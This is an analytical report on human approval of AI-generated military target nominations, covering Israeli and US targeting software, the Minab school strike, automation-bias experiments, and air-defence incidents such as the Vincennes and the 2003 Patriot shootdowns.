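Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that more time would not fix the problem. The law requires a judgment about the person's situation, such as whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting at that moment. She says a target profile consists of data points that the software selected because they correlate, and that an approver who receives only the profile can't recover the context. She exempts software that only presents information for people to assess.

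This seems right about an approver who sees only a name and a score. It is less convincing as a claim about all such systems, because a designer can attach the evidence to the recommendation. Israel's software apparently let analysts double-click a prediction to see what lay behind it. Senior commanders had less information, since their reports did not distinguish algorithmic findings from human ones. One former senior official doubted that even the people writing those reports knew the difference. These commanders could not have decided to be more careful with the machine's nominations, because they didn't know which ones they were.

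### The arithmetic of review time

Suppose software produces 1,000 target nominations a day, and a headquarters has 20 approvers who each work a 12-hour shift. Together they have 240 hours, or 14.4 minutes per nomination if they work without breaks, discussion or technical delays. If they spent only 20 seconds on each nomination, all 1,000 would take 5.6 person-hours, and one approver could finish them in less than half a shift.

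| Time per nomination | Person-hours for 1,000 nominations | Approvers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 5 |
| 14.4 minutes | 240 | 20 |
| 5 hours | 5,000 | 417 |

The three-minute and five-hour rows use the ends of the Post's range. An army would need more than 400 approvers on duty every day to spend five hours vetting each of 1,000 daily nominations, and each approver would need enough training to spot a bad nomination.

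A few hard cases also leave less than the average time for the rest. If 40 of the 1,000 nominations need five hours each, they use 200 of the 240 hours and leave two and a half minutes for each of the others. If two people must review every nomination separately, the original average of 14.4 minutes falls to 7.2 minutes per review.

A commander can also start with the time needed for each review and calculate how many cases the staff can handle. Twenty approvers who need an hour per case can handle 240 cases a day, so a headquarters could cap its daily nominations at 240. A commander who sets both the number of staff and the daily number of attacks also sets the average review time, even if she doesn't intend to.

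Extra review time helps only if the approver has independent evidence to check. Some cases don't need extra time, such as a truck with a red cross on its roof, which an approver may be able to reject in just 20 seconds.

### Decisions made before the approver sees the case

Commanders can decide much of an individual case by setting general rules. The simplest rule is a cut-off score, which works for people much as it does for Maven's yellow boxes. If 1,000 people score above 90 on a system like Lavender and 5,000 score above 70, lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 adds 4,000 names. An approver who receives the names one at a time may not notice that the commander has lowered the standard of evidence.

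Limits on accepted civilian casualties work in a similar way. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, told the Post that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for a high-level terrorist. Soldiers told the Israeli group Breaking the Silence that in the Gaza war it rose to about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member, and the New York Times put the number at 20. For senior targets, a source quoted by Common Dreams said the limit rose from dozens of civilians in earlier operations to hundreds. The earlier figure conflicts with Mimran's ratio for 2014, so the starting point is uncertain, but the accounts agree that the limits rose steeply. The IDF says its assessments comply with the law of armed conflict.

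With a limit of 15 civilian deaths, a nomination with an estimate of 12 can go forward without debate, because the approver only checks that the estimate is below the limit. Under the principle of proportionality, she should compare those deaths with the advantage of the particular attack, but a fixed limit allows the same number of civilian deaths for every low-level member. It also makes the estimate decisive, even though it may be crude.

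A soldier described one such estimate to the Post. His unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower to estimate how many people remained in a district, then divided that estimate by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the system showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

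The occupancy rate is an average for the whole district, so it doesn't show which buildings are still occupied. In a hypothetical district with 4,000 residents where the tower detects 1,000 people, the rate is 25 percent and the light turns green, even though one apartment block could be empty while all 40 residents of the next are still at home. The soldier also objected that the method missed people whose phones were switched off and children without phones. He thought telephoning residents to ask whether they were home would have been more accurate but far slower.

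A blanket authorisation goes further by removing the need to justify each target. Under the sweeping approval that +972 described, officers could treat a person's presence on Lavender's list as enough reason to attack. If they still checked that the target was male, they would catch few errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people are nominated wrongly, and five of those 100 are women. The check would catch those five errors and miss the other 95.

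Quotas discourage reviewers from rejecting targets. If a headquarters must supply 100 targets by evening and has exactly 100 nominations, every rejection creates more work for the person who made it. An unwritten demand can have the same effect. The IDF turned to Gospel to keep up the pace of bombing after its target bank ran low, and in those conditions a careful analyst can look like an obstacle. Yossi Sariel, the intelligence commander who championed the software, wrote before the war about using AI to "blast open" the "human bottleneck".

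There is a good case for some of these rules, because commanders can set a casualty limit calmly, with lawyers present, and a low limit restrains a junior officer who might otherwise approve almost anything. The IDF say their tools have reduced collateral damage and made targeting more accurate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that the evidence points more to speed than to accuracy. Public evidence can't separate the software's effect from that of the thresholds, because both changed what Israel attacked. Kahn and colleagues are still right to look at commanders, because if the permitted number of civilian deaths rises from one to 15, even a perfectly attentive approver who follows the rules will authorise attacks that the old rules would have stopped.

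### Approval in the war against Iran

American officials have given far less detail about approvals in the Iran war than Israeli soldiers gave about Gaza. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets. Staff had once needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of that work in several minutes. Maven processed the initial intelligence before the later reviews, so those reviewers worked from its output.

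US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. A letter from Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026) refers to preselected lists of verified targets, so staff had done at least some of the checking beforehand, and the 86-second average doesn't show how long each approval took. The Pentagon told Bloomberg, in the report that NDTV carried, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The statement doesn't give the number of people who approved the targets or the time they took.

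Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, whose staff might have objected to recommended targets. He cut several teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in total. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Such teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Their review had become routine, though it was never mandatory.

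### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab. Bloomberg puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Iranian claims ranged from 168 to 180, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*.

The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed and recorded changes at the site as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting. That database still listed the site as a military facility. Staff entered it into Maven under that label with other potential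 targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

Nobody from a civilian-harm team reviewed the strike on the school. Officials blamed staff cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning, though it is unclear whether its checks would have identified a problem. CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, said senior commanders also bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date, and approved strikes including this one. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency".

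No official finding that AI caused the strike has been published. Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times' Bloomberg reporters that overreliance on AI contributed to it, along with the outdated intelligence, the rush and the staff cuts. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, though it isn't clear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true, since software can work as its supplier specified while users skip a check because they believe the software is doing it. Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already found some anomalies.

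The CNN report makes it harder to put most of the blame on the software. If commanders knew that the intelligence was old and approved the strikes anyway, they might have done the same after another warning on the screen. They had the authority to refuse and some reason to do so. A recent satellite image might have changed their minds, since it could have shown a playground where the database recorded a military facility.

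In September 2026 the UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The mission said the failure "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility. Trump said in July that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

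The Pentagon opened a formal investigation into the Iran school strike in March, under a general from outside Central Command. Officials say it has been nearly complete for several months, but the department says publicly that it is continuing. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. Negotiators were still working on the combined bill in mid-November and expected a final text in early December, according to London Business News' *‘Shield Trump, abandon Ukraine’*, which relayed NBC's reporting.

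## What experiments show about people who review AI recommendations

A few research teams have run experiments with tasks that loosely resemble military review. They show participants a target whose identity the researchers already know, give them advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how often they follow it. Real events don't allow this kind of test, since nobody can rerun the first day of the Iran war with more careful approvers. The results are useful, but several of the published percentages measure something narrower than they appear to.

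### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then classified ten more, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each and some of the features hidden.

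After most answers, participants received a recommendation from either a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm". The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training, and they randomized whether its advice was right. Participants could then keep their answer or switch.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people switched their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They suggest that beginners are wary of AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and people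 with a lot of exposure trust it about the right amount.

Switching isn't always an error. A participant who moves from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well, but the curve combines these switches with those from right to wrong. A smaller analysis separates the two. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of these switches that were corrections rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased. This is better evidence for the paper's theory than the curve is.

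The participants also did little better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 aircraft right out of five when guessing would average 2.5. People who are close to guessing have little reason to defend their first answer, so their willingness to switch may not tell us much about how readily a trained analyst would.

### Cadets, civilians and three denominators

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They calculated error rates only from the easier rounds, in which participants could find the answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. The paper also gives rates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent for what appears to be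 the same measure.

The two pairs of figures have different denominators. The first pair comes from 20 cases in 516 trials for the cadets and 143 in 1,592 for the civilians. Those totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. The cadets played 1,180 easy rounds, five each, and the AI advised them in roughly four-ninths of those, or about 524, which is close to 516. About half of that advice would have been right.

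The second pair covers only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Halving the first totals, with no adjustment, gives almost the same result: 7.8 percent for cadets and 18.0 percent for civilians. The second pair is the more relevant one for judging what happens when the AI is wrong. Wrong advice persuaded cadets about one time in twelve and civilians nearly one time in five.

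Even these figures probably understate how persuasive the advice was. If a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was wrong too, they agreed, and she had no right answer to abandon. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right and the civilians 52 percent. If they did equally well in the easy rounds, which is only an assumption, the rates look like this:

| Rounds counted | Cadets who followed wrong advice | Civilians who followed wrong advice |
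|---|---|---|
| All easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Easy rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Easy rounds in which wrong AI advice contradicted a right answer (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The paper's figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report that 44.4 percent of cadet trials and 45.1 percent of civilian trials showed aversion, which they define as rejecting correct advice. They count advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. A cadet who recognised an enemy aircraft and kept her answer when the AI agreed would therefore seem to count as having rejected its advice.

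In most of the 229 cases counted as "aversion", the cadets had probably agreed with the AI from the start. The AI gave right advice in only about 258 of the 516 trials. If all 229 cases were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89 percent of the trials with right advice, although the same cadets got 77 percent right during practice.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. They still conclude that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that cadets and civilians were about equally averse. Neither conclusion is reliable if the counts include people who already agreed with the advice. This gap in the evidence matters because rejecting correct information from a machine can also kill people. The crew of the USS Vincennes did so in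 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner.

The finding that wrong advice misled a smaller share of cadets than of civilians is better supported, but its cause is unclear. The paper suggests that military education and exposure to AI may have helped, but can't prove it. Other differences between the groups could also explain the result. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and the civilians had answered three years earlier. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. The difference in how many were misled remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

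Once the analysis separated cadets from civilians, a person's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. This counts against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets, though the analysis tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier study. Even so, an army can't assume that a course on machine learning will produce the cadets' results.

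Whether the adviser was described as extensively tested affected the cadets more than whether it was a human or an AI. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when it was described that way and in 4.6 percent when it was not. The paper's summary tables give higher switching rates than its text, so the ratio is more reliable than the levels. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, and it would be in a unit where such descriptions are true. But the "extensively tested" adviser in the experiment was no more accurate than the other one, and a supplier's unsupported claim about testing might have the same effect on an approver.

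### Reversing a decision to kill

Participants deferred to the machine far more often in two experiments that gave them no way to check its advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, told participants that they were operating an armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, eight images appeared for 650 milliseconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The participant decided from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, decided again, and chose whether to fire a missile.

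The robot told participants it could make mistakes, and its opinions were random. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases where the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 72.1 percent before the robot spoke to 53.8 percent after it disagreed. In the second, with 423 people, they reversed it in 67.3 percent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so the thought of killing someone did restrain them somewhat.

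The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized machine in the room had no more influence than a projection on a screen. In the second experiment, some participants worked with a device that only displayed its verdict in a text box, which is closer to how targeting software usually looks than a humanoid is. They still reversed 65.1 percent of the decisions it disagreed with.

It would be unfair to call all of these people gullible. They didn't know that the advice was random, and on average they were only about 55 percent confident in their own answers. They also couldn't easily have found out. Someone who is right 72 percent of the time would disagree with a 90 percent accurate partner in about four trials out of 12, and with a random partner in six. Few people would notice that difference, especially without being told which answers were correct.

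The robot's agreement also made participants who kept their answer about 16 percentage points more confident, although its opinion was random and gave them no new information. In a headquarters, a commander told that the analyst and the system both identified a launcher could become more confident too, by mistaking this for two separate pieces of evidence.

These reversal rates aren't directly comparable with the cadets' error rates, because Holbrook and colleagues counted reversals only when the robot disagreed, and some of the reversals were corrections. The tasks also differed, since a cadet in an easy round could look at the wing again, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. An approver with the drone footage in front of her is closer to the cadet's situation, and one who receives a name and a score is closer to that of Holbrook's participants. Holbrook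 and colleagues say that their task was not meant to model military target identification.

### What serving officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for senior posts. The survey used a conjoint experiment: officers judged hypothetical systems whose features varied at random, which let the researcher work out which features changed their answers. A non-lethal purpose, greater precision, some human control and international oversight each increased officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. Officers also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. According to the article, research on senior British officers found that they considered largely similar factors. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) had earlier reported that service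 members questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a comparably strong enemy.

Lushenko argues that these results contradict the claim that soldiers uncritically defer to machines. They do show that officers can distinguish between systems when someone describes the differences. But the officers were not tested on whether they would catch a wrong nomination, and an officer who gives careful opinions in a survey may still approve whatever appears on the screen when tired on a night shift. Trusting a system more because a human controls it is also somewhat circular. If a commander relaxes because an approver is checking the nominations, and the approver checks less carefully because the software is good, the commander is relying on scrutiny that the approver isn't providing.

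### What a given catch rate achieves

None of these experiments measures how many bad strikes human approval prevents. A simple calculation shows what that number would depend on.

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers approve 855 (95 percent) of the 900 right ones. If they catch half of the wrong ones, they approve 905 targets in total, of which 50, or 5.5 percent, are wrong. If they catch only a tenth, they approve 945, of which 90, or 9.5 percent, are wrong.

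| Share of wrong nominations caught | Wrong nominations approved | Total approved | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| 0% | 100 | 955 | 10.5% |
| 5% | 95 | 950 | 10.0% |
| 10% | 90 | 945 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 50 | 905 | 5.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |

In the 5 percent row, reviewers reject right and wrong nominations at the same rate, which reduces the number of attacks but doesn't change the share that are wrong. If they catch fewer of the wrong ones, the approved list is shorter than the software's list but contains a slightly larger share of wrong nominations. A headquarters could truthfully report that its staff reviewed all 1,000 nominations and rejected 55, even if the wrong share had fallen by only half a percentage point.

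### Why better software can make reviewers worse

Improving the software often reduces the reviewer's errors overall but makes her review less effective. In a 2016 review of earlier studies, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied (reported by Kahn and colleagues).

Part of the reason is that approvers get little practice at spotting errors when errors are rare. An approver who reviews 50 nominations per shift sees five wrong ones if a tenth are wrong. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, she sees one every 20 shifts and may not recognise it. Almost every check confirms that the machine was right, so checking starts to feel like wasted effort.

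Rare errors also make a reviewer's objections less credible, even if she stays just as alert. Suppose she objects to half of the software's wrong nominations and 5 percent of the right ones. When 100 nominations in 1,000 are wrong, she objects 95 times and is right in 50 of them. When only ten are wrong, she objects about 55 times and is right in five, so roughly ten of every eleven objections delay a valid target. She and her superiors will notice, and after a month, deferring to the software can seem sensible.

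More accurate software can still reduce the number of errors that get through, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If the software in the earlier example improves so that only 20 nominations are wrong, and reviewers catch a tenth of them, 18 wrong nominations get through, far fewer than the 50 that got through when reviewers caught half of 100. A modest improvement is riskier. If wrong nominations fall from 100 to 50 while the catch rate falls from half to a tenth, 45 still get through, only five fewer than before. If the headquarters then doubles the number of nominations because it trusts the system more, 90 get through.

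A commander therefore can't assume that the share of errors staff catch is independent of how often the software makes them. A reviewer's results with last year's version may not apply to this year's, and the change is hard for the people involved to notice because everyone is making fewer visible mistakes.

### Answering before the machine does

In all four aircraft and drone experiments, participants answered before they saw any advice. But approvers usually see the yellow box or the nomination first, so they examine evidence that already has a conclusion attached.

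Seeing the AI's answer first changes what a reviewer looks for. Someone who has to identify a blurred truck without a label must consider several possibilities. If the truck is already labelled "rocket launcher", she may simply look for a long tube on its back, find something long, and stop. She also can't know afterwards what she would have thought without the label, so a disagreement that might have exposed an error never occurs. The published error rates could therefore be too low for approvers who see the AI's nomination first.

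An army can copy the experimental order by showing the analyst the footage without the software's label, recording her answer, and only then revealing the label. This exposes disagreements, and a sudden rise in their number can show that the model has started to fail, perhaps because the weather or the terrain has changed. The procedure takes more time, but a headquarters could use it for a random tenth of its nominations and for every target where a mistake would be hard to justify.

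Holbrook's participants all recorded a first answer, and most still gave way when the robot disagreed, so recording a first answer isn't enough. A disagreement has to lead to something other than asking the same person to choose again. The case could go to a second analyst who doesn't know which answer came from the machine, or the disagreement could trigger a search for a new source, such as a fresh satellite image.

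Explanations are a less certain remedy. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the best designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. An approver who reads "94 percent match: chassis, heat signature, location" may feel that she has checked the target when she has only read the system's explanation for the match.

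In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) propose reducing automation bias through training, design and organisational processes. Training should cover the particular system's failures, since general enthusiasm for AI may make the problem worse. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a civilian experiment with real and synthetic faces in which people with a positive view of AI may have been easier to mislead.

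### Seeding the queue with known errors

A headquarters rarely knows how many of its nominations are wrong, so it can't tell whether its staff reject enough of them. It can find out by inserting known errors. An exercise team labels footage of a known delivery truck as a rocket launcher and puts it in the queue with the ordinary nominations. Reviewers know the team does this, but not when.

If a reviewer catches 25 out of 50 such errors, her catch rate is about 50 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish her from someone who catches 10 percent. The method also counteracts the effect of the errors' rarity, because a reviewer who would otherwise see one wrong nomination a month now sees several a week and learns whether she caught each one.

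A seeded nomination must never reach a weapon, so the software has to block its release regardless of what the reviewer decides. The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. A bus labelled as a launcher would be easy to catch and would inflate reviewers' scores. A school with an old military label and a plausible file would test whether reviewers look for a recent image. Some reviewers may start treating every odd case as a test, which is tolerable if it makes them check but dangerous if it makes them careless about the result. Seeding also can't reveal launchers that the software never nominated.

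### What the laboratory leaves out

About half of the advice in the laboratory was wrong. Military software that was wrong that often would be nearly useless for telling friend from enemy, so approvers will normally work with more accurate systems. If the accuracy paradox holds for them, they may be less alert than the participants were.

Fatigue was also minimal. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, whereas targeting staff work 12-hour shifts. A civilian study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), gives a hint of what longer review involves. Its participants, psychologists and computer scientists, had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI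 was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. This is efficient, but it would miss a wrong nomination made with high confidence, as the school in Minab may have been.

Faas and colleagues also draw on a list of requirements for effective oversight that includes being in a fit state to do the job and motivated to do it properly. The six conditions earlier in this report don't mention either. An approver might have independent evidence, enough time, the right training and full authority, and still approve nominations without properly checking them because she is exhausted or no longer believes the work matters.

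Stakes and orders are harder to simulate. The cadets' reward for taking part was worth 0.1 percent of the points in their course. Real consequences could make people more careful, but they could also make them more eager to share the blame with a machine. No participant had a superior who wanted 100 targets by evening or had to explain to a colonel why she had delayed a strike. Such pressure seems unlikely to improve the catch rate.

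Reviewers might do better in teams and with independent intelligence. Participants in the experiments worked alone and could not telephone a nearby unit or ask for another sensor. A second reviewer who starts from separate evidence can catch what the first missed, but may look less carefully if they know a colleague has already approved the target. The experiments tested only responses to advice, so they did not measure what people do when the software fails to flag a visible launcher.

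Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the work with sergeants, mid-career officers and teams. An exercise like the 18th Airborne Corps's Scarlet Dragon would suit this well because it already has targeting staff, software and time pressure, and the organisers can know which targets are real.

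## Air and missile defence that fires under human supervision

Armed forces let machines fire in defence long before they considered it for most attacks, mainly because delay is more dangerous in defence. If a ship's crew spends an extra ten seconds deciding about an incoming missile, it may lose the ship, whereas an army whose officer spends an extra hour deciding about the truck may lose only a target.

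Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, dates the change to the 1960s, when low-flying anti-ship missiles began to outpace human reactions. By the late 1970s, navies had guns such as the American Phalanx, which can track and target a missile without an operator's help. Defence was also comparatively easy to automate, because few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at twice the speed of sound, and a missile has no passengers and can't surrender. Failing to fire also seemed much worse than firing by mistake. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) on Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, estimate that failing to fire at a missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten, which is true of a fighter jet but not of an airliner.

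### How long a person has

If a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 680 metres a second, the missile will arrive in 29 seconds. The crew has much less time than that to decide whether to fire. The table assumes that the ship needs ten seconds to track and classify the missile, that its interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second, and that the closest safe distance for an interception is 3 kilometres. In the second column, the first interception happens at 8 kilometres, which leaves time for another shot if the first misses.

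| | One attempt | Time for a second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Missile reaches the interception point after | 25 s | 17.6 s |
| Interceptor's flight time | 3 s | 8 s |
| Tracking and classification | 10 s | 10 s |
| Left for a human decision | 12 s | None |

Twelve seconds is slightly more than participants had in the aircraft-recognition experiments, but they were not under fire. Two missiles arriving together would halve the time available for each. A commander who wants time for a second interception attempt has to let the system fire the first shot without waiting for approval.

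Other threats are slower. The MIT slides give flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile and six to seven for another, although a battery doesn't see the whole flight. The 29-second case therefore justifies automatic fire against some targets, but not against everything the same radar can detect.

### What the operator can see and stop

In manual operation, the computer displays what the radar has found, and the operator chooses a target and fires. Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires approval of each shot. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless somebody stops it, according to *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who has worked with the system for more than 35 years. A Patriot crew can switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode, which are levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, by flipping a switch.

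Aegis, which links the radar, displays and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers, can work with more or less human involvement. Crews write rules in advance for which objects it may engage, for example by speed, height and direction. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each rocket will land and does not intercept those heading for open ground. Its operators can approve launches, though public accounts differ on how often it fires without approval. Phalanx is a ship's last layer of defence and has the least time to react, so the crew's main decision is when to put it in automatic mode.

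According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot operator sees the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. Friendly aircraft should answer a coded radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF). An aircraft that does not answer may be an enemy, or a friendly one with broken equipment.

The operator can withhold approval, switch on a "hold fire" setting, or put the launchers on standby so that they can't fire. Patriot crews can also abort an interceptor in flight, which isn't possible with Phalanx shells.

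Commanders set the engagement limits beforehand. They can restrict automatic fire to one sector or one type of target and reserve corridors for friendly aircraft. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot's role was to stop ballistic missiles, not to provide general air defence, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Much of this automation follows fixed rules and involves no machine learning. Patriot's makers adapted the rules for its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system from the early 1970s that defended against nuclear missiles. In a nuclear war, Safeguard would have fired at the edge of space, where it had little chance of hitting a friendly aircraft. Patriot operates lower, in crowded airspace, and Hawley calls its rules "brittle" because they work poorly in ambiguous cases.

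A machine-learning classifier fails differently from the older systems. It may misidentify objects unlike those in its training data, as Maven did outside the desert, and engineers can't read through its rules to find out why. But with both kinds of software, the supervisor has to notice within seconds that a seemingly certain identification is wrong. Experience with the older systems is therefore good evidence about human supervision of AI, though it is a poor guide to how often AI will make mistakes.

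### Did the Vincennes crew override the computer?

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas seven minutes earlier. People often cite this as a case where the computer was right and the crew overrode it.

The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), partly supports this. Data tapes from the ship's Aegis system showed the airliner climbing steadily inside its air corridor and sending a civilian identification code. But the captain, Will Rogers, heard that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards him. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he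 had relied on the system's data alone.

But neither Rogers nor his air warfare adviser seems to have seen the data and rejected it. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft. One operator kept calling out a falling altitude, although his own console would have shown it rising. The adviser passed this on without checking the readout in front of him, and later explained that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The large screens in the command area could not show altitude in real time, so Rogers couldn't easily catch the mistake by looking up.

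The false F-14 label probably came from a real signal. An operator had selected the airliner on his display, but his IFF equipment kept querying the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds as the plane flew away. The inquiry thought that a military aircraft on the ground there had probably replied. The crew attached that aircraft's code to the airliner, relying too heavily on this machine reading and neglecting another.

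Senior officers disagreed about whether reporting the correct altitude would have saved the plane. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this report had determined the outcome. The aircraft was still approaching, it hadn't answered repeated warnings, and Aegis could not identify its type.

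Crowe has a point about the limits of the data, but some of the crew of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, correctly suspected that the aircraft was an airliner, and their captain judged that it was no threat. His job was easier, since he wasn't in a gun battle and the plane wasn't flying towards his ship.

The inquiry's finding that nobody deserved punishment should be treated with some caution because the American military was investigating itself. The tapes are stronger evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe at first announced that the plane was diving and outside its normal corridor. That account might have gone uncorrected without the tapes.

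### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused any damage. The board criticised how Patriot dealt with aircraft and other objects in the air. The military's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which is meant to recognise friendly aircraft, performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links to other air defences were so weak that a battery could be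 "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign. American Patriot units fired at only 11 targets, and two of those were friendly aircraft that they wrongly shot down. This was 18 percent of their engagements, though only about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties. When real missiles are this rare, even a tiny chance of misclassifying each friendly plane can make a large share of the shots wrong.

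Before the second shootdown, commanders had put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that Patriot could not fire until somebody made one ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, detected the F/A-18 instead and shot it down.

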